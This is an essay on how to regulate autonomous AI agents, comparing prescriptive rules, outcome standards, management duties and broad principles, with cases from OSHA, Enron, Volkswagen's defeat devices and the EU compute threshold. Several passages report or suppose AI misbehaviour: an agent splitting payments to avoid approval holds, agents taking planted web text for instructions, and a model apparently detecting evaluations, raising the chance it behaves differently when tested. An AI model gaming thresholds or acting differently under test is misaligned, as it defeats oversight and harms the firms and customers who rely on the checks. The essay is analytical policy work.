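# Prescriptive rules or outcome-based principles for governing autonomous AI agents

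## AI agents and the four ways to write a safety requirement

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little human direction. Governments that want agents to be safe have to decide what to require of the firms behind them and how to word the requirement. A regulator can write it in four ways. It can order a firm to install a particular safeguard, set a result and leave the method open, order the firm to study its own hazards and plan against them, or set a broad duty such as "reasonable care" and judge the firm's conduct after something has gone wrong. Regulators of food, chemicals, offshore oil and finance have tried these forms for decades, and much of the evidence on how each might work for agents comes from those industries.

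### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

An AI agent can act directly, whereas a chatbot gives an answer that a person reads before deciding what to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending machine to run. Claude's task was to choose the stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It identified the speciality drinks the staff wanted and found them, but by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Claude had sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who requested a lower price, and it never detected that people were exploiting its pricing. At one point it also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

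Anthropic tried again months later with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", and the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The sums were trivial, but a regulator would recognise several difficulties. Nobody checked Claude's decision before the sale. The trouble also developed over many steps, so a test of single answers could easily have missed it. An agent's abilities depend on its tools, and a model with access to a bank account can cause losses that it could not cause without that access. The newsroom was also a different setting from the office where Anthropic had improved the system. The gap between development and use is usually wider in ordinary commerce, because the developer (the firm that builds the model or agent) is often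 a different company from the deployer (the firm that puts it to use). Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and that its risk stays fairly stable afterwards, and that neither assumption holds for agents.

Those trials date from 2025. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they take many steps that no human reviews individually.

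### The four styles on a grid

A *prescriptive rule* specifies the exact safeguard or action in advance. An *outcome standard* (or performance standard) requires a measurable result and lets the firm reach it by any method. *Management-based regulation* requires the firm to analyse its own hazards, write a plan to control them, follow the plan and keep records. A *principle* states the requirement in general terms, and regulators or courts settle its meaning case by case, often after the event. *Flexible regulation* refers to the last three types, which normally leave the choice of safeguard to the firm.

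The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, classified these choices in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore oil. The report's second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, classifies legal commands by whether they require an action (a means) or a result (an end), and by whether they target a single contributor to the problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro").

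American car regulation shows the difference in breadth. To reduce crash deaths, the federal traffic safety agency has issued hundreds of standards on features such as lighting, braking and stability, each aimed at one cause. For fuel economy, the same agency sets an average that a manufacturer's whole fleet must reach, and the manufacturer decides whether to change the engines, the weight or the mix of cars it sells.

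| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow (micro)** | Prescriptive rules: install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at a set interval | Outcome standards: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level; show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| **Broad (macro)** | Management-based regulation: analyse threats and risks; run a safety management programme; revise the plan at regular intervals | General duties and liability: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

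Management-based regulation falls under means because the firm must do the analysis and write the plan, even though it can choose its own valves and software. This classification surprises many people, since the approach's supporters advertise its flexibility. The law professor Cary Coglianese, in the slides *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*, describes this cell as "mandated actions aimed to induce managers to focus on the ultimate problem".

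The everyday labels hide the differences between the four types of requirement. "Prescriptive" usually refers to narrow means, yet a duty to write a plan also prescribes an action. "Performance-based" is worse, because regulators use it for both measurable limits and management duties. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) traces the committee's work to a growing interest in management duties and criticizes the same mislabelling. So a minister who promises "performance-based" rules for AI may mean a test that an agent must pass or a document that its owner must write, and evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does.

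People discussing AI also use the label "guardrails". Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), place guardrails in the narrow row, as fixed designs or fixed levels of performance. They doubt that a regulator can set such requirements in advance for such a varied technology, and prefer management duties. One of their examples shows how a narrow rule on means can fail to prevent discrimination: a model barred from using racial variables may still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race.

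The grid classifies single commands. An industry's body of law can contain hundreds of them, of every type, and one sentence may combine two. For example, a regulation may require workers to wear protective equipment (means) that has passed a fire test (ends).

### One hazard, four requirements

Suppose a wholesaler gives an AI agent the job of restocking its warehouse. The agent watches stock levels, compares suppliers, places orders and pays the invoices from a company account, which also holds deposits from customers. The hazard is unauthorised payment: money leaves the account for something that nobody with authority approved. A forged invoice could cause it. So could a line of text on a supplier's website that the agent takes for an instruction, or a plain mistake about the budget. Here is a prescriptive rule against it, with invented figures:

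> The firm shall block every payment above $500 until a named employee has approved it through a separate login, and shall keep the approval log for two years.

The wholesaler knows exactly what to build. An inspector can attempt an unapproved payment of $501, then check a sample of large payments for matching approvals, and neither test takes much knowledge of AI. But if the agent sends forty payments of $490 to a fraudster, the wholesaler has still complied. The regulator chose the threshold and the method, so the regulator bears the risk that they don't work, including the risk that an employee with two hundred approvals a day doesn't read them.

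An outcome standard moves that doubt:

> In each quarter, no more than one in every 100,000 of the agent's payments shall be unauthorised.

Now the wholesaler may keep the approval step, confine the agent to known suppliers, have a second model check every invoice, or try something new. It has to find out for itself which of these works, because too many unauthorised payments in a quarter put it in breach, however hard it tried to prevent them. The inspector has to count unauthorised payments, including those the firm never noticed, so somebody must first define "unauthorised" quite precisely.

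A very low failure rate is also hard to verify from real payments. If payments go wrong independently of one another, a firm needs about 300,000 in a row without a failure before it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. At 2,000 payments a quarter, that takes more than 37 years. A regulator would probably use a test on simulated purchases instead, which would leave doubt about whether the simulation resembles real trade.

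A management duty asks the firm to do the thinking:

> The firm shall identify the ways its agent could make an unauthorised payment, adopt a written plan to control each, follow the plan, keep records, and revise the plan every six months and after any incident.

Someone at the wholesaler must list hazards such as forged invoices, planted instructions, orders split to stay under a limit and stolen passwords, then choose a control for each and train people to use it. Reading the plan and comparing it with the logs is routine for the inspector, but judging whether the list of hazards is complete takes expertise. The National Academies identify a lack of that expertise, in agencies and in smaller firms, as a weakness of this style of requirement. The firm is responsible for hazards it should have found and steps it skipped, but an unauthorised payment does not by itself put it in breach. If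 the firm planned honestly but the plan was inadequate, the inspector who accepted it shares responsibility for the error.

The principle is the shortest:

> A firm that lets an AI agent spend money shall take reasonable care to prevent unauthorised payments.

The wholesaler must decide what care is reasonable and be ready to defend it. Before a loss, an inspector has no fixed item to check, though she can ask the firm to explain its decision. After a loss, a regulator or a court looks at what the firm knew, what similar firms were doing and what further precautions would have cost. Until then the firm bears nearly all the legal uncertainty, which each ruling reduces a little for later firms. The prospect of liability puts pressure only on a firm that expects to pay. The National Academies note that firms may underestimate their liability because they do not believe an accident will happen,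 or because bankruptcy limits what they could lose. In that case the risk falls on the customers whose deposits were in the account.

The wholesaler might install the same $500 approval step under all four texts. The National Academies similarly use wet-floor signs to illustrate how the threat of liability can lead to the same precaution as a detailed rule. The texts differ in who chooses the precaution, who may replace it without permission, and who is responsible when it fails.

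### What a requirement targets and how specific it is

The phrase "outcome-based principle" runs two separate choices together. "Outcome-based" describes what the requirement targets: a result, as opposed to a particular safeguard or a way of managing. "Principle" describes its specificity, meaning how much the wording leaves to judgement. (A more specific requirement leaves less.)

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, place safety requirements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, on a spectrum of specificity. At one end is a requirement that such systems "should be safe and secure", and at the other is an order to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Specific wording gives developers more certainty and is easier to enforce than broad wording, but it is less adaptable, can go out of date quickly and can encourage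 box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues think the right level of specificity can differ between two requirements in the same law and can change over time.

A requirement can be specific or loose, whatever it targets. The regulator could make the wholesaler's management duty very specific by adding an annex of fourteen hazards that every plan must cover, a weekly trial with 200 forged invoices and a reporting form due within ten days. The firm would still have a duty to plan, but would have little left to decide. "Payments shall be acceptably secure" is loose because it targets a result that nobody can measure. A requirement for a safeguard can also be loose, as in "the firm shall install suitable approval controls".

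Principles therefore fit the grid only roughly. The grid sorts requirements by target, and its broad-ends corner holds both loose and tight ones. The American duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards belongs there as a principle because it specifies a result in general words. "The firm shall repay every unauthorised payment in full" belongs there too, but it leaves almost nothing to judgement once the parties agree on what was unauthorised. "Reasonable care" specifies no result, and it resembles the other two mainly in that somebody judges the firm after the harm. Outcome standards also fall into more than one cell, since the fleet average for fuel economy is both exact and broad.

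A success with measurable emission limits supports exact outcome standards, but it provides very little evidence about whether a vague duty to achieve good outcomes would work.

### Duties on firms and instructions to agents

All four texts above address the wholesaler. Developers also write rules for the AI system itself, often in similar language. A recent example is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft from September 2026. In *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, Revell (2026) reports that the code should guide the development of models from 2027 and aims to keep humans in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

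That aim reads like a principle, but the draft is not regulation, which the National Academies define as a binding government command to a person or organisation that bears the consequences of disobeying. The draft is directed at a model, which cannot pay a fine, and it takes effect through the way the developer builds and trains that model. Microsoft's separate *ai code of conduct* for customers does place duties on firms, but by contract rather than by law. Customers who build on Microsoft's AI services must put strong technical controls on what their applications decide and do, including applications that act autonomously.

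An instruction to the agent can still be part of how a firm complies. The wholesaler could tell its agent never to pay without approval. That would meet the outcome standard if it worked, but not the prescriptive rule, which requires a block that holds whatever the agent decides. Instructions can fail. Claude was instructed to run its vending machine at a profit, but it gave the employees discounts when they asked.

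## Prescriptive rules: certainty, enforcement and going out of date

A regulator that orders firms to block agents' payments above $500 has to choose the amount and the method before anything has gone wrong. If it asks only for reasonable care, it can leave both questions until there is a case to judge. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared what each choice costs. (Kaplow's "standard" is a principle such as reasonable care, not an outcome standard.)

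A rule takes more work to write than a principle, because the authorities have to research the question and settle the answer in advance. But under a principle, every firm has to work out what the law requires, often with a lawyer, and an inspector or a court has to repeat that work when judging what the firm did. Kaplow also expects firms to be more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires.

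The value of a prescriptive rule therefore depends largely on how often the same question comes up. If ten thousand firms let agents pay invoices, and all need to know when a person must approve a payment, one rule set in advance avoids ten thousand separate inquiries. If only one firm has an agent that bids at art auctions, writing a rule for it would probably waste the regulator's time.

Kaplow separates this question of timing from the question of detail. The common complaint that fixed rules ban harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct is partly a complaint about simple rules. A regulator willing to do the extra work can write a rule with twenty conditions that fits its purpose much better.

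### Three tests of a rule's wording

In an earlier article, *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver examines how much detail is worth having in a rule. He tests a rule for three qualities. It is *transparent* if its words mean the same thing to everyone concerned, *accessible* if people can apply it to their own case without much effort, and *congruent* if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

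Diver's example is an American rule that barred people from piloting commercial airliners once they turned 60. Suppose the aim is for pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. A regulator could word the requirement in several ways:

| Wording | Transparent | Accessible | Congruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after turning 60 | Yes | Yes | Poorly: it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some unsafe ones flying |
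| Nobody may fly who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident | No | Short, but the judgement is hard | In theory, if everyone reads "unreasonable" as intended |
| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on fall in listed combinations | Yes | No | Probably quite well |

The trade-off remains when a rule allows exceptions. If the regulator lets fit pilots continue past 60, it has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while "able to run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but tests little of what flying requires. In Diver's terms, making a rule clearer can reduce mistakes in applying it but add mistakes in writing it.

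Software can apply detailed rules more easily than people can. A medical examiner would struggle with pages of tables, but a payment system can check forty conditions in a fraction of a second before each transfer. A detailed rule for agents could therefore be clear and fit its purpose closely without burdening the people who follow it. The regulator would still have to write the conditions and keep them current.

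Diver expects clear rules to be most useful where offences are easy to hide and where officials handle many cases. In an earlier study of four federal agencies, Diver found that the mine safety agency, which had the largest caseload, also had the clearest rules on penalties. Diver expects regulators to prefer flexible or intricate requirements where misclassifying someone would have very serious consequences.

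### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow's comparison can be turned into a rough calculation. A rule is worth writing when:

> cases per month × months before it is outdated × saving per case > extra cost of writing it

Suppose a rule on payment approvals costs $6 million more to write than a principle but saves $50 of legal and inspection time in every case. These numbers are invented.

| | Cases per month | Months before outdated | Total saving | Gain or loss after writing costs |
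|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change, few cases | 2,000 | 96 | $9.6 million | +$3.6 million |
| Fast change, few cases | 2,000 | 18 | $1.8 million | −$4.2 million |
| Fast change, many cases | 20,000 | 18 | $18 million | +$12 million |

AI agent technology changes fast, which makes rules go out of date sooner. But agents also perform huge numbers of similar actions, so even a short-lived rule may apply to enough cases to be worthwhile.

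The number of cases depends more on the number of firms and policies than on the number of payments, because a firm whose agent makes a million payments under one approval policy has made one decision about what the law requires. Disputes about individual payments add to the count.

The actions also have to be similar enough for one rule to cover them. Coglianese and Crum point out that regulation generalises about a fairly stable class of things, whereas AI products differ in their design, uses and ways of failing. If ten kinds of agent need ten different rules, each may take nearly as much work to write as a single general rule but cover only a tenth of the cases. Coglianese and Crum make an exception for narrow jobs. A regulator could reasonably expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other brakes.

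### How long rules take to write

The months in the calculation begin only when the rule takes effect, and by then the regulator may have spent years on it. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the 58 significant standards that the American workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), issued between 1981 and 2010. (OSHA calls its regulations "standards", but many are prescriptive rules.) The 58 standards took an average of 93 months from the first public notice to the final text. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds, took about 19 years. These figures leave out standards that OSHA had not finished, including one on silica dust that it began in 1997.

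If a rule published in December 2026 had taken as long as the average OSHA rule, work on it would have begun in March 2019. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs but was not built to take actions.

OSHA is unusually slow to adopt rules. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that it needs about one and a half times as long as the Environmental Protection Agency does, and that the Transportation Department finishes its rules in half OSHA's time or less. That implies roughly five years for an environmental rule and less than four for a transportation rule, which is still a long time in AI.

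Some of the delay comes from the law, which requires OSHA to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each industry it affects. GAO reports that just designing a survey of firms and getting it approved takes at least a year. Where Congress or a court set a timetable, the average fell to 55 months, and in at least three of those nine cases a statute also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps. So a legislature can get rules faster if it accepts less consultation or less analysis.

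Regulators are also slow to remove outdated rules. In its first years OSHA adopted many requirements from voluntary industry codes, and GAO found that the vast majority had never changed, despite decades of new equipment. Meat inspection similarly continued to rely on sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect bacteria, after the knowledge behind it was out of date. The calculation above overstates the value of rules because it treats outdated ones as harmless. If the 18-month rule with 2,000 cases a month stayed in force for another five years and wasted $20 per case, it would lose a further $2.4 million.

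A broad duty can partly fill the gap while a specific rule is missing. In 2009 OSHA took action against a large retailer under the general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, after a holiday crowd had crushed one of its workers to death.

### A threshold as a target

Even an up-to-date rule can fail if firms organise their business to get around it. The best-known example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron made heavy use of special purpose entities, which are separate companies that a sponsor creates for a narrow purpose, such as a single transaction. A sponsor normally had to include such an entity's debts and losses in its own accounts unless independent investors controlled the entity and had contributed at least a fixed minimum percentage of its capital as equity.

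The test was meant to show that somebody independent bore a real risk. But the required percentage was small, and once outsiders had supplied it, the sponsor could bear the risk on nearly all the remaining money and still keep the entity's debts off its own balance sheet. Enron's finance staff could calculate how much outside money each deal needed, and they built entities to meet that requirement.

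Some of the entities did not meet even that test. Robert Herdman, the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), testified that Enron had admitted leaving out three entities that belonged in its accounts, Oil and Gas Investor reported. One entity, Chewco, had too little outside equity. Enron then had to restate its accounts for 1997 through 1999, according to a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives. The fixed percentage made it easy to design entities that followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose, though it also gave accountants a definite ground for saying that Chewco had broken the rule.

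After the scandal, Congress ordered an SEC study, which advised standard-setters to avoid percentage tests because "financial engineers" could comply technically while evading the intent, according to the business magazine CFO. The accounting rule-makers had already replaced the old test for these entities with a broader one, though CFO noted when it came out that nobody yet knew whether it would prevent abuse.

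With AI agents, a threshold can fail without anyone planning to evade it. An agent that has to complete a $2,000 purchase might split it into five payments of $400 because larger payments keep getting held for approval.

### The grain-dust limit

OSHA's rule on grain dust is a more encouraging case. In December 1977 alone, five explosions killed 59 people at American grain elevators, where merchants store and move grain. A dust explosion needs fuel, a source of heat, oxygen and a confined space. The first blast often shakes loose dust lying around the building, which then explodes too. A National Academy of Sciences study in the early 1980s attributed 85% of the deaths to these secondary explosions.

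The rule, which OSHA issued at the end of 1987, limits the dust that fuels these explosions. A grain elevator operator must immediately remove any dust more than an eighth of an inch (about 3 mm) deep from the floor in priority areas, including anywhere within 35 feet of an indoor bucket elevator, the machine that lifts the grain. An inspector can check the depth with a ruler. An operator may use another method if it can show that the protection is equivalent.

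According to industry figures in OSHA's look-back review (2003), explosions fell from an average of 21 a year in the decade before the rule to 12 a year in the decade after, and deaths fell from 11 a year to 1. In a longer government series, deaths fell from 7.3 a year to 2.3, and OSHA credits the rule with the whole reduction of five deaths a year.

That is too generous, as the industry's figures for shorter periods make clear:

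| Yearly average | 1977/78–1982 | 1983–1987 | 1988–1992 | 1993–1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all facilities | 20 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Explosions, all facilities | 25 | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Explosions, grain elevators only | 21 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

Most of the fall in deaths came before the final rule. The series also begins with the catastrophe of December 1977, which accounts for more than half of the deaths in the first period, so almost any later period would look better. OSHA says some operators acted early, after seeing its safety advice and proposed rule, and the industry was meanwhile moving bucket elevators outside and installing better equipment. A court suspended the dust limit for part of the "after" period, from January 1989 until August 1990, while OSHA reconsidered the costs. The standard also requires worker training and a written cleaning programme, so the figures do not isolate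 the effect of the dust limit.

The same table allows a better comparison, because the dust limit applies to grain elevators but not to mills. Explosions at elevators fell from 12 a year in 1983–1987 to 6 in 1993–1997, while those at other facilities (the total minus elevators) rose from about 6 to about 8. The numbers are small and rounded, and elevators may have improved for other reasons, but this is what one would expect if the dust limit had helped.

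The improvement also lasted. The National Grain and Feed Association's *Dramatic Decline in Number and Severity of Explosions* (2025) reports 58% fewer explosions and 94% fewer deaths in 2006–2016 than in 1976–1985, although the industry handled much more grain. The association challenged OSHA's standard in court in the 1980s but now calls it effective. OSHA had the advantage that grain dust burns the same way today as it did in 1987.

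### Computing power as a bright line

Legislators have no direct measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so they use the amount of computation used in training as a rough substitute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications), and it imposes extra duties on the model's developer.

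The threshold uses computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for potential harm. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By Diver's tests, the threshold is therefore very transparent and fairly accessible, but it is weak on congruence because neither the link between computation and capability nor the link between capability and harm is fixed.

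The link between training compute and capability was weakening within months of the Act's passage in 2024. That December the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the leading American ones on many standard tests. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek came in below the threshold by using methods that got more from each operation, without engineering its way around the rule as Enron had.

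A higher threshold can cover no existing systems at first. The American executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models, and Schuett and colleagues observed in 2024 that it covered only systems more advanced than any in existence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A fixed threshold can also become too low as larger training runs become routine and once-exceptional models fall behind the best.

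For agents, the link to harm is even weaker, because the training total does not measure an agent's tools, its permissions or how long it can work on a problem. The wholesaler could give its agent access to the company account without changing the training total.

By 2026, the European threshold still made it easy to identify developers with very large training runs, but it had become a poor way to separate dangerous models from safe ones. The Act partly allows for this: the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, a developer above it can argue that its model does not present the risk, and the Commission can change the number without a new act of parliament. These provisions help the threshold serve its purpose, but they create the problem that Diver identified in exceptions for healthy pilots, because a developer below 10^25 can no longer be certain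 that the extra duties will not apply.

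## Outcome standards: regulating by results that can be tested

The European compute threshold is a proxy for a danger that legislators cannot measure directly. Car emissions are easier to limit, because a regulator can measure the pollution at the tailpipe, cap it and leave the engineering to the manufacturer.

The appeal of an outcome standard is mostly cost. Suppose two wholesalers use purchasing agents, and a regulator orders both to have an employee approve every order. The first places a few large orders and pays $10,000 a year for the checks. The second places thousands of small ones and pays $400,000, although it could get the same protection for $30,000 by limiting its agent to known suppliers. Under an outcome standard the two firms would spend $40,000 between them instead of $410,000. (These figures are invented.)

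The saving is real only if the cheaper method protects as well as the more expensive one. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), calls it a crucial assumption that a standard will achieve results close to those it mandates. That requires someone to be able to measure the result, and a test that predicts what happens in ordinary use. Measurement can also come too late. New Zealand's performance-based building rules contributed to a crisis of leaky and mouldy buildings, nearly 90,000 of them by some counts. A leak may take years to show, and in the meantime builders put up more houses the same way.

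### The diesel tests

For an official emissions test, a technician puts the car on a dynamometer, a treadmill for cars, and runs it through a sequence of speeds while instruments sample the exhaust. The sequence is fixed so that regulators can compare cars.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel's position helps identify a test because nobody steers a car on a treadmill. When the readings matched a test, the emission controls ran in full. In normal driving the software cut them back, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

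Regulators learned of the deception only after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a small non-profit, paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road. One of them, a Jetta, exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times, Fortune (2015) reported, while similar cars passed in the California regulator's laboratory. By then the deception had lasted nearly seven years. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the judgment against the company at $14.7 billion.

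Coglianese and Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017) mainly recounts an earlier case, in which the makers of heavy truck engines programmed them in much the same way. The engines passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions measured at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (turning force). But after a truck had been on the open road for some time, its computer reset the engine for fuel economy and responsiveness, and emissions rose above the limit. The paper reports more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which one estimate equated with adding 65 million cars to the roads, and which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

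The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers paid $83 million. This was a record for the agency at the time, but no more than about $83 per excess ton. Lockwood (2015) notes in *Why VW's 'defeat device' is different from what happened in trucking* that they did not admit guilt. Critics of the EPA at the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, point out that the engines met the agency's standards on its own test, which simulated only city driving. The manufacturers could therefore argue that they had complied, if the legal limit is whatever the test measures.

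In response, the EPA relied on a separate ban on "defeat devices", controls that make a vehicle's emission system less effective in normal use. Deciding whether an engine setting is a defeat device or a legitimate adjustment requires judgement about its purpose, so even this precise outcome standard needed a looser requirement alongside it.

The settlement also introduced an emission limit that applied on the road. ICCT's *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* explains that regulators had relied on the laboratory because testing a heavy engine meant taking it out of the truck, which was too expensive to do often. In the 1990s the EPA and several universities developed portable equipment that could measure exhaust while a truck was working. The on-road limit was usually 1.25 or 1.5 times the laboratory one, to allow for rougher conditions, and manufacturers had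 to do most of the testing. Road testing became mandatory in 2007, nine years after the settlement. The EPA did not extend it to diesel passenger cars, and Volkswagen began selling cars with cheating software about two years later.

### How a test becomes the target

*How They Did It*, an analysis of the defeat-device software by Contag, Li and colleagues, traces the opportunity to cheat to two features of emissions testing. Regulators treated the car as a black box, measuring the exhaust without examining what produced it, and they ran the test in a standard form. Both features are attractive because the first leaves manufacturers free to choose their methods and the second treats all manufacturers alike.

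Firms have an incentive to focus on the test because doing well in it gets them permission to sell. The regulator won't notice money spent on conditions outside the test, and that spending may make the product slower or more expensive. A firm can cheat, as Volkswagen did, but a firm acting in good faith will also tend to concentrate on what is tested. Flexibility adds to the problem because the regulator has not fixed a method that an inspector could check directly. Banks that are allowed to calculate their own risks have a similar incentive when they choose a model.

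Designing a product to pass a test can cause harm even without deceit, as it did with American airbags. The early safety test used crash dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed bags that inflated with the force needed for a man of that size. The bags protected many people, but they also killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required tests with dummies of several sizes.

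A regulator can make a test harder to target by varying it or by measuring products in use, as the EPA did with trucks. But this gives manufacturers less certainty. If each faces a different, unannounced test, they can't know in advance exactly what will pass, and one may fail a harder test than its rival faced.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a regulator runs n trials of an agent and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a completely clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

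> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. For a limit of one in a million, the regulator needs about three million clean trials, and more if any of them fails:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below one in a million |
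|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

A computer can simulate three million purchases, far more trials than anyone could run by crashing cars. Testing longer tasks at that scale is harder because if each trial takes an agent an hour, three million trials would take a thousand machines about four months, running day and night.

Requiring three million clean runs would also exclude good agents. An agent that fails once in two million runs is twice as safe as the limit requires, but has only a 22% chance of passing. An agent right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer submits 20 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to 64%, so the regulator needs to know about every attempt.

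The arithmetic also depends on the trials being independent and similar to real use, and agents can easily break both conditions. Suppose the three million simulated purchases come from 3,000 invoice templates, each used a thousand times with different names and amounts. If the agent's mistakes depend on the template, the regulator has effectively run about 3,000 trials, and the bound is one in 1,000.

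An agent's failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If an agent fails on one foreign invoice in 10,000 and never on a domestic one, its failure rate will be one in a million on a test where 1% of the invoices are foreign. A customer whose invoices are 30% foreign will see a failure rate 30 times as high with the same agent.

When the developer replaces the model, the old trials were of a product no longer in use, and someone must judge how far they apply to the new one. Criminals also make trial results harder to rely on, because the invoices they send are not a random sample. Someone who finds a forgery that works will send it to every firm using that agent.

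### Testing agents

Developers acknowledge the gap between their tests and real use. When OpenAI previewed its model GPT-5.6, it wrote that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI also gave its staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and observed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. Observation in use exposed a fault in the test, much as portable equipment did for trucks. This worked because few people had access and OpenAI was watching, conditions that do not hold after a general release.

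An agent may also be able to tell a test from real work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), the safety document published with the model, reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. This does not prove that the model behaves worse outside tests. But Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests, whereas a model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. If a model does behave differently when it detects a test, even three million clean runs that it recognised as tests would put no bound on its failure rate in tasks it treats as involving real money.

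Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has warned that governance based on AI capabilities relies on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

### The dispute over a perplexity limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting the capability of the models themselves, on a scale that does not depend on how a model behaves in a staged task. The scale is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in the text, the evaluator records the probability p that the model gave to the correct one:

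> loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens
>
> perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the proposed limit is a floor that developers agree not to go below.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's figures. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity (the loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

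Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on this a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, and they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. So far, the proposal is a principle with a suggested way of measuring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

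The instrument fixes one fault of the compute threshold. DeepSeek stayed under the European threshold by getting more out of each operation, and a perplexity score would reflect that kind of efficiency gain. But the score comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

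Pachocki concedes the omission, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's figures and publishes Anthropic's own, but finds three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit, beginning with this one. The comparisons below use OpenAI's models and a combined score for general capability, as reported by Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

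| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
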